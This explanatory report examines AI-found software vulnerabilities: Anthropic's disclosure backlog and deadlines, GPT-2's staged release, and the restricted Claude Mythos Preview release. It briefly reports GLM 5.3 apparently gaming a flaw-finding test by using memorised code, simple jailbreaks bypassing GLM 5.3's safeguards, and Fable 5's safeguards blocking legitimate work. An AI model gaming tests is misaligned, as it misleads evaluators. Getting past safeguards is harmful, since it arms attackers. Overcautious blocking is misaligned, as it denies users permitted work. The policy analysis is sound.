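Reported flaws are a small part of what Claude has found. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its 23,019 candidate flaws at the pace of its first 60 days.

The queue has grown since then. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of candidates by about 91 a day. Both figures are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicate reports in the autumn and the November total includes candidates from other Claude models, but these details are too small to explain the gap. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to the company's limited human capacity to check findings.

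While a finding waits to be reported, somebody else can discover the same flaw. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 that the ledger marked as fixed, they made up 9% of that group. AISLE had also found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

The 9% is not a rediscovery rate for the whole list. Anthropic mostly publishes flaws that have a patch, which pushes the share up, and programmers may have removed some of these flaws by accident. The figure also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and told nobody.

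No deadline limits how long a finding waits in the queue, because the clock starts when Anthropic sends the report. Suppose again that a third of flaws have a second finder within 90 days. A 30-day embargo then results in about 2 days of hidden exposure. If the finding first spends four months in the queue, the total is about 41 days, or about 74 with a 90-day embargo. Shortening the embargo therefore reduces exposure considerably, but most of the remaining exposure comes from the queue.

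### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

On 16 November, Anthropic announced new deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
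| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for shortening its timelines. When one model can find a flaw, other models are increasingly likely to find it too, and models can now help write fixes. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Project Zero had announced a cut to its own timelines three days earlier, also citing rediscovery.

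The argument about fixes is weaker. Models can write patches, and Lbath and colleagues cite one programme whose maintainers merged 69% of the patches it offered. But Anthropic attaches a candidate patch to its reports where it can, and 12% of them have led to a fix so far, so writing the patch is probably not the main obstacle. Somebody still has to confirm the flaw, check that the patch breaks nothing else, release it and explain it to users.

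Anthropic has also reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This may make 30 days look more generous than it is, because the average covers only flaws that already had a patch, 75 of 530 in May. It leaves out slower repairs until they are finished, and flaws that are never repaired.

Anthropic makes several exceptions. It will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets maintainers who are making progress ask for 14 more days. If they disagree with Anthropic about severity, Anthropic normally uses their rating. Since maintainers tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does, many 30-day deadlines may become 45-day ones.

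The largest exception covers findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to these. If the reports Anthropic sends directly count as unreviewed, unreviewed findings made up 63% of its reports up to November.

Anthropic had not kept to its old 90-day deadline either. Garrity noticed in June that ten findings were past it and still unpublished, with 168 more due within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, after which it will publish. Zorz notes that the deadline these flaws have already passed was three times as long.

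The delay eased the pressure on overloaded maintainers, but it also weakened the threat that makes a deadline work, because maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences have less reason to expect the next one to be enforced.

### When reports outrun repair

A disclosure deadline assumes that the people who receive a report could fix the flaw in time if they made it a priority. This was mostly true of the companies that sped up under ZDI's first deadline. A project already working at full capacity can't speed up the same way.

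Suppose a project receives 30 valid reports a month and can fix 20, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by 10 a month, so a report that arrives in month $t$ waits about $t/2$ months. The project begins to miss a 90-day deadline after six months and a 30-day deadline after two. From then on, 10 of every 30 flaws become public without a fix, whichever deadline applies. The longer deadline only postpones the problem, and it keeps the unfixed flaws secret for longer while others may be finding them.

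A short deadline does more harm when reports arrive in bursts, even if the project could keep up on average. If 40 reports arrive at once and none in the next two months, a project that can fix 20 a month can fix them all within 90 days, but a 30-day deadline leaves 20 public and unfixed. When the desktop software project GNOME cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 in August, the open-source developer Sebastian Pipping wrote on the oss-security list that he would not be amused by such a deadline, especially when several cases arrive at nearly the same time.

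GNOME's experience suggests that most of the lost 60 days were of little use. According to GNOME (2026), its maintainers usually fix a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all. After publication, people who don't normally work on the program sometimes try to fix it, so a long embargo only delayed them. In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Coopersmith (2026) replied to Pipping that the claim was that very few flaws are fixed between day 31 and day 90, not that most are fixed within 30 days. This is the impression of the person who tracked GNOME's reports, without published totals, and other projects may differ.

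Anthropic handles bursts by agreeing on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project. This protects the maintainers, but the findings they can't yet take stay with Anthropic, where no deadline applies and users don't know about them. A shorter deadline makes unfixed flaws public sooner, and a slower pace keeps them with Anthropic longer, but only more repair work reduces their number.

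### What maintainers have said

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Daniel Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) describes the load on curl, which he founded. By May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and the reports were better than ever, which made the work harder to put off. Stenberg was spending almost all his time verifying reports, writing patches and drafting advisories, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Halfway through one release cycle, curl already had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities.

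The curl project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August to let its maintainers rest. It exempted customers with paid support contracts and told everyone else that emergencies would have to wait until August (curl, 2026). If Anthropic's new policy had been in force, the deadline for a serious flaw reported on 1 July would have expired before anyone at curl read the report.

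In October Anthropic introduced a free service for projects that want its findings as soon as Claude produces them, without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, many projects are already overwhelmed, and the service is meant for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It removes the bottleneck at the outside firms but leaves maintainers to check the findings.

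Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude to scan their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Stenberg mainly asked for companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, though he did not expect them to. Lbath and colleagues likewise advise funders to spend more on reviewing reports and writing patches than on finding further flaws.

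## GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

Software flaws can usually be fixed eventually, even when maintainers are overloaded. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known AI research company, tried a delay similar to a disclosure embargo with something that had no fix. It withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, because people might misuse it. Over the next nine months it released progressively larger versions until the full model was public.

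GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce one good passage, whereas current models write long documents and working software. Its release is still a useful case because people on every side of the debate argued by comparison with software flaws. The Decoder compares OpenAI's staged release with Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### Nine months in four steps

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and noted that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had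 long debated what to publish. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and release it themselves. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

Unlike an embargo, the February plan had no end date. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it moved to what it called staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with partners in AI and security.

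| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What others had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Nothing public of this kind |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Another team had built GROVER, a similar model, and held back its large versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Others had released larger language models |

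(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.)

In deciding whether to release each larger version, OpenAI considered how easily people could use it to write coherent text, how soon others would release something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. A vulnerability disclosure deadline leaves little room for such judgements.

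### Replication as the counterpart of rediscovery

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that training a copy of the model in a month on rented machines would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Training one over ten months on purchased hardware would cost about $20,000. He expected that nobody would succeed for at least a couple of months.

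Howard saw some merit in the delay. Nobody can prepare for a powerful tool that appears without warning, and he compared that to a zero-day. But he thought the most dangerous users would be foreign governments, which could easily pay for their own copy, and that withholding the model would mainly stop small organisations, including people who might build defences with it. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

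His cost estimate held up. In August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published a full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They adapted the public code for GROVER, rebuilt the training text by following links from Reddit as OpenAI had, and used about $50,000 worth of computing time from Google. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

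They gave two reasons for publishing. OpenAI's delay depended on the model being hard to copy, and they had shown that many other people could copy it. They also argued that defenders needed large language models, which were the best tool available for countering machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions, without success.

The students already knew that the model existed, roughly how OpenAI had built it and how well it worked, whereas a second finder has to discover the flaw. The closest parallel among software cases is the Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs, because OpenAI had likewise published the description and withheld the working model. The delay could therefore last only until somebody built a working model from the description, which took about six months.

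Others replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a version in 2019 and decided not to release it. In *Addendum* he conceded that it was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made "rookie mistakes" in testing it, such as letting training text into the test data. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Like duplicate bug reports, these replications show how feasible the work was, but not whether anyone hostile had done it, because all of the groups were willing to talk to OpenAI.

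The announcement may have caused some of the copying. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that he suspected there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. Nobody can test that, and the GROVER team had a separate reason, to study how fake news might be generated. But the subtitle of the students' post, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, fits Clark's suspicion. The Meltdown embargo had a similar effect when its unexplained repair work prompted the Graz researchers to investigate.

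Staged releases can leak, too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the model's parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What OpenAI and its partners learned

OpenAI chose the four research organisations with which it shared the unreleased model, which gave it some control over who would examine its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access, so that researchers would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding. CERT/CC plays a comparable part in software, as an outside organisation that decides whom to tell about a vulnerability.

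**How people judged the text.** Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group 72% found them credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as somebody running a disinformation campaign would. In a later survey, readers scored the text's credibility out of 10:

| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
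| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1,558 million | 6.91 |

OpenAI said that the small gain from the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. Releasing in stages has the advantage of letting a developer measure what each step adds. But by the same measure, OpenAI had already made the larger jump in August, and a developer who considers only the next step can make a large total increase through a series of small ones.

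The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI saw some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no actual cases, and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI trained a second model to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a website receives a million posts written by people and 10,000 written by GPT-2. A detector that is right about 95% of each would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 50,000 human ones, so 84% of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only 1,000 human posts, about 9% of all the posts it flagged. OpenAI also found that larger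 models were harder to detect, and that further training of GPT-2 made detection less accurate.

The University of Texas at Austin studied that last problem, while the University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.

OpenAI's detector was the closest thing to a patch, but it made many mistakes, websites had to choose to run it, and publishing it helped people learn how to evade it. OpenAI also advised the public to become more sceptical of what they read online.

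OpenAI gave detection as one reason for releasing the full model, since detectors improve when they train on the output of larger models. But defenders could already train a basic detector without the model, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each of the four sizes, including the unreleased ones. They needed the model mainly to study versions that others had altered, so OpenAI's reason seems to support only part of the students' claim that defenders need the model itself.

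By November the delay had little effect, because the students' copy had been public for more than two months. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give others a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

Clark concluded in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly years later and with much better models. Misuse spread when tools became very easy to use, which GPT-2 was not. He also thinks OpenAI should have backed more of its warnings with experiments, as it did for fake news. Clark puts the cost of training a copy of GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, so it halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen by about half during the staged release alone.

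### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

Gokaslan told the Oxford researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that publication delays for software flaws are often only about a month, so he considered OpenAI's delay of several months excessive. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people on both sides were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether they applied. Their 2020 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, sets out what determines whether publishing something dangerous helps attackers or defenders more.

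Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other anyway, or if they can't use it. It most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who benefits most depends on what is published. A new idea helps experts, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

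Defenders gain from publication if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge, if it brings more people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if it can reach those who need it. The table applies these questions to the two cases:

| Question | Software flaw | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Quite likely, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some governments could, but most wrongdoers couldn't |
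| Would defenders get it anyway? | Often not, since it may be one hidden flaw among many | Large platforms probably would, and the danger is obvious |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only partial ones, such as detection |
| Can the solution reach everyone? | Often automatically | Only if people and institutions change their habits |

The last two rows matter most to the argument. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI automates things people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social life. In 2019, for example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "vulnerability" was people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can change. Software that spots fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to avoid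 detection. When the GROVER team filtered the model's articles through its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing.

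Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also addresses the students' claim that others would soon publish a copy anyway. They think researchers should ignore that likelihood and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can excuse publishing by pointing to everyone else. That makes sense when a field can agree on a rule, but in 2019 this field had only partly done so. Hugging Face, which builds language software, and the GROVER team held back their large models, but Salesforce published its own at once. Members of linux-distros have accepted the list's rules, whereas nobody had agreed to anything with OpenAI. In that situation, a developer has to consider likely copies when deciding how long to wait.

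### Flaws without a fix and harms with one

Shevlane and Dafoe overstate how easily software flaws can be fixed. They write that patches fully resolve a flaw and spread easily, but some computers stay unpatched for months even with automatic updates, and many devices never get an update. Flaws like Meltdown and Spectre have no easy fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe give an older example from outside software. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock system. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building. Locksmiths, who were used to keeping such things quiet, called him irresponsible. In computer security, publishing a flaw normally leads to a repair, but publishing this one mostly did not.

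Some AI harms, however, are fairly easy to fix. A company can protect itself from a faked voice by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they send money. This doesn't require detecting fakes or distrusting voices in general. A website can limit how many posts a new account makes, whether a person or a machine wrote them. OpenAI similarly advised combining detection with metadata, which describes a text's origin rather than its wording. These measures are imperfect and each organisation has to adopt them, but the same is true of many patches.

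So whether somebody can feasibly repair a weakness matters more than whether it involves software or AI. Shevlane and Dafoe partly make this point, since they expect digital systems to be easier to repair than physical or social ones, whichever technology the attacker uses. People's susceptibility to convincing propaganda is hard to repair. A delay can postpone the harm and give people time to think, but when it ends they are about as exposed as before.

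A model that finds flaws in software is far more powerful than GPT-2, but delaying its release could leave users safer than they were at the start, because programmers can patch each flaw it finds. The patches would have to be written and installed before somebody else has a model as good.

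## Claude Mythos Preview, an embargo on a capability

Anthropic tried such a delay in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking software, to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a model as good. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) announced GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that, in a test by Anthropic, built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

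### What Anthropic held back

Mythos Preview could find software flaws, but a main reason for its limited release was its skill at building exploits for them, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). The model could turn a flaw into a limited power over a program, such as reading private memory, and then combine several of these powers into a complete attack. When researchers at Anthropic gave it 18 recent Firefox patches, it built exploits for 8 of them on its own. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 patched flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

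The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners that build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it would make models of this class generally available once it had those safeguards.

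On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards, and limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the US government ordered the company to shut both models down that month, and Mythos 5 returned to about 100 vetted US organisations on 26 June.

### How far this was an embargo

Like the Linux distributors or the companies that heard early about Meltdown, Glasswing's partners were a chosen group who could make repairs and had a head start on everyone else. Anthropic also expected the advantage to be temporary, saying from the beginning that other developers would soon have similar models.

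But the embargo on the model had no end date. Anthropic's condition for a general release was better safeguards, and nobody outside the company could predict when it would be met. There was also no single fix to wait for. While the model was under embargo, the partners had to search their own code, and each of the thousands of flaws they found needed its own patch and its own ordinary embargo.

A capability embargo can also keep protecting people after a patch appears. Withholding a model that turns patches into exploits slows attackers who study the fix and gives users more time to install every patch, including those for flaws found without the model. The benefit shrinks as other available models gain the same ability.

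Being left out also has different consequences. A distributor that misses an embargoed email loses a few days of preparation, while a hospital or small software company outside Glasswing lost the use of a tool that could have found its flaws. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects that the restriction kept the best model from defenders while open-weight models nearly as good were spreading to criminals, who can run them privately. The public release of Fable 5 only partly answers this objection, because its safeguards also block some legitimate work, as Madhavapeddy found in August.

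Neither Anthropic's May update nor Epoch AI's review of the model in June reports a leak. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company is unlikely to announce a leak in a progress report. Leaks would also work differently than in an ordinary embargo, because partners send requests to a model that runs on somebody else's servers. A careless partner could share a login or a list of flaws but not the model itself, and Anthropic could cancel the login. Theft of the model's parameters would be permanent, as it was for Stable Diffusion in 2022. The head start could end even without a leak, because competitors were training their own models.

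### What the partners did with it

In the first month, the partners together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release.

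Anthropic published no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners fixed. Public records suggest that companies repaired a lot of their own code in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 2.8 times as many CVE records from vendors and projects about their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose only 1.6 times, although they had been growing faster than vendor and project records since 2022. Many of these vendors weren't Glasswing partners, and other models were available to them, so the count doesn't isolate Mythos Preview's contribution.

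### Whether the advance was large

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most test whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

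Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to partners. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hides differences in ability.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge, because models already score near the maximum on the public benchmarks for it. Epoch AI instead counted the high and critical flaws published by 21 large organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a much better model, or only a sudden rise in spending on searches. The single flaw that curl's maintainers confirmed was minor, and they had already used several AI scanners. The startup AISLE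 also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

If that is right, the restriction was better targeted than its critics acknowledge. It denied attackers the skill in which the model was furthest ahead, while defenders outside the programme could still find many of the flaws in their software with public models. Those defenders did lose some help in checking which flaws were real, which takes a lot of work, because a working exploit is the quickest proof.

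### How long the lead lasted

Three releases could mark the end of the lead. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, came out on 13 June, 67 days after Glasswing began, and SecureWorld says it was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws. Ten days later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a closed OpenAI model, was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August. The company ran a small embargo of its own, giving selected security partners access and holding back the parameters for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of August, 143 days after Glasswing began, anyone could download the model.

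*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work with Anthropic, treats GLM 5.3 as the arrival of the comparable models that the company had warned about. In tests on browser engine flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so the test doesn't show a clear difference between the two models. Simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

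Z.ai's own figures are less favourable to its model. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0%. The near-tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated, and the model is given a description of each flaw and only has to produce an input that triggers it. ExploitBench requires the model to take control of a browser's JavaScript engine with its usual defences switched on.

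Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones include those by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security company Irregular ran its own test of GLM 5.3, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular gave no lag in months, so the lag in its row starts from the first closed model that did as well.

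| Who measured | Open model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM 5.3 | Browser exploits, against Mythos Preview | Under 5 |
| CAISI | GLM 5.2 and 5.3 | Its own security tests | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM 5.2 | Short, narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM 5.2 | Long simulated attacks on networks | 7 |
| Barry | GLM 5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular | GLM 5.3 | Attacks with many dependent steps | About 8 |
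| Lbath and colleagues | Best open models since 2024 | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Several | First documented use on real software, for finding flaws and proving them real | 10 to 14 |

The type of task explains much of the spread. Open models trail least on short tasks and most on long ones, where an early mistake spoils the steps that follow. Z.ai had also trained GLM 5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, which would help it more in a test of browser exploits than in one that requires moving through a whole network.

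The estimated gap also depends on the period measured. Lbath and colleagues fitted a line through scores since 2024, when the gap was wider. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models in its earlier tests, and 4 to 7 months for GLM 5.2. The longest figures in the table count the time until someone documents that an open model has done the work on real software. Lbath and colleagues call these figures upper bounds because a model can be able to do the work long before anyone documents it.

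Remembering code from training can make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM 5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, sometimes as an early clue. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether this makes open models' lag look longer or shorter.

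The figures also measure different things. CAISI, AISI and Barry estimated how long ago the best closed model was at the open model's level. Barry puts GLM 5.3 level with the best closed model of January or February 2026, two months or more before Mythos Preview existed. On that index the lead had not ended by August, and with a steady lag of six to seven months it would have lasted until October or November. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM 5.3 directly with Mythos Preview and found no clear gap. Both results can be correct, because a model may catch up on browser exploits long before it catches up on the fifteen benchmarks together. An attacker needs only the skill for a particular attack, so the shorter figure is safer for planning.

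The effects of GLM 5.3's release are hard to see so far. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the AI analyst Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its parameters came out. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence, though, because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its maker, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

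### Comparing the lead with the time to repair

Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw 30 days into the programme. If it fixes its own code as fast as Chrome's developers fix AI-found flaws, it releases the patch about three weeks later. If it takes as long as ZDI's typical vendor, roughly 107 days, it releases the patch on day 137. Users then install the patch at the rate in Qualys's 2025 figures. The table shows the share of machines patched on the day the lead ends.

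| Length of the lead | Patch ready in 21 days | Patch ready in 107 days |
|---|---|---|
| 67 days (until GLM 5.2) | 39% | 0% |
| 143 days (until GLM 5.3's parameters) | 87% | 17% |
| 213 days (a seven-month lag) | 91% | 84% |

A lead of just under five months was therefore long enough for organisations that could fix their own code quickly, but much too short for those working at the usual speed. The disagreement over whether the lead was five or seven months matters for slow vendors, because five months would protect almost none of their users and seven would protect most of them. There is less time to fix a flaw found on day 100, and even if a patch came out 21 days later, only about half of the machines would have it when GLM 5.3 became available.

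A longer lead would have helped less with the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported in bulk, because maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could fix the flaws.

The table assumes that attackers can do nothing before the lead ends. This overstates the embargo's benefit, because they had other models and their own skill. But the table also counts every unpatched machine as lost on the last day, which understates the benefit because attackers never use most flaws.

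### What a short lead is for

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues that the first developer to reach a capability pays a great deal for it, but the price then falls quickly, so stopping the spread for good would mean controlling more and more people through increasingly intrusive rules about computers and research. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the interval to prepare.

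Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown had explained why there is an interval before a capability spreads in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips and training methods improve, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach new levels for the same money, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to encounter a new danger first, and can warn everyone else before it spreads.

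A simple formula shows what sets the length. If the cost of a given capability halves every $h$ months, a developer with one $k$-th of the leader's budget gets there after

$$\text{lag} = h \log_2 k$$

Clark's figures for GPT-2 imply that costs halve every eight months, and at that rate a developer with a quarter of the budget would need 16 months to catch up. The measured lags for hacking are much shorter, so costs must be falling faster, or the followers have more than a quarter of the budget, or they save effort by knowing what to aim for. The main weakness of relying on this buffer is that nobody chooses its length. A vendor facing a disclosure deadline knows how many days it has, but Glasswing's partners could not have known in April whether they had two months or eight.

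Someone also has to announce that a buffer has begun. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which borrows from vulnerability disclosure. Developers, outside testers and others who find evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, a clearing house for the US government. The coordinator would judge which reports matter and pass them to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. Some reporting could be compulsory.

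In the Mythos case, Anthropic itself found the capability, judged the danger and chose who would get access. A coordinator would have had no products to sell to the partners, and it might have chosen differently, for instance by including more of the hospitals and utilities that heard late about Meltdown. It might also have given the government a planned role before the shutdown in June.

On the other hand, defenders in 2026 lacked access to the model and, above all, people to write and install patches, and a clearing house supplies neither. They already had the information, because Anthropic had announced the model publicly on the first day. Unlike a report about a software flaw, a report that a model can build exploits doesn't show vendors what to repair, only that all software needs attention. The proposal would help more with a capability that a developer hasn't announced, but even then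 a US coordinator would depend on foreign developers such as Z.ai choosing to take part.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restriction in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a barrier that can fail all at once. They favour resilience, meaning many separate defences, mostly outside the model, that work whoever has the technology. They would also give defenders AI tools to search their own code for flaws before attackers do.

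The evidence on defences mostly agrees with them. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 measures against AI-driven hacking, and only one earned the top grade, writing software in languages that rule out common memory errors. Automatic updates rated moderate. Identity checks and other controls on who may use a model rated weak, because nobody has measured any effect on misuse. (None of the 15 has faced a test against an AI attacker.)

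Writing new code in safer languages cut memory errors from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, though much of the old code remains in use. A lead of five months is too short for that kind of change, but it is long enough to patch flaws in the old code if the code's owners have the staff to do it.
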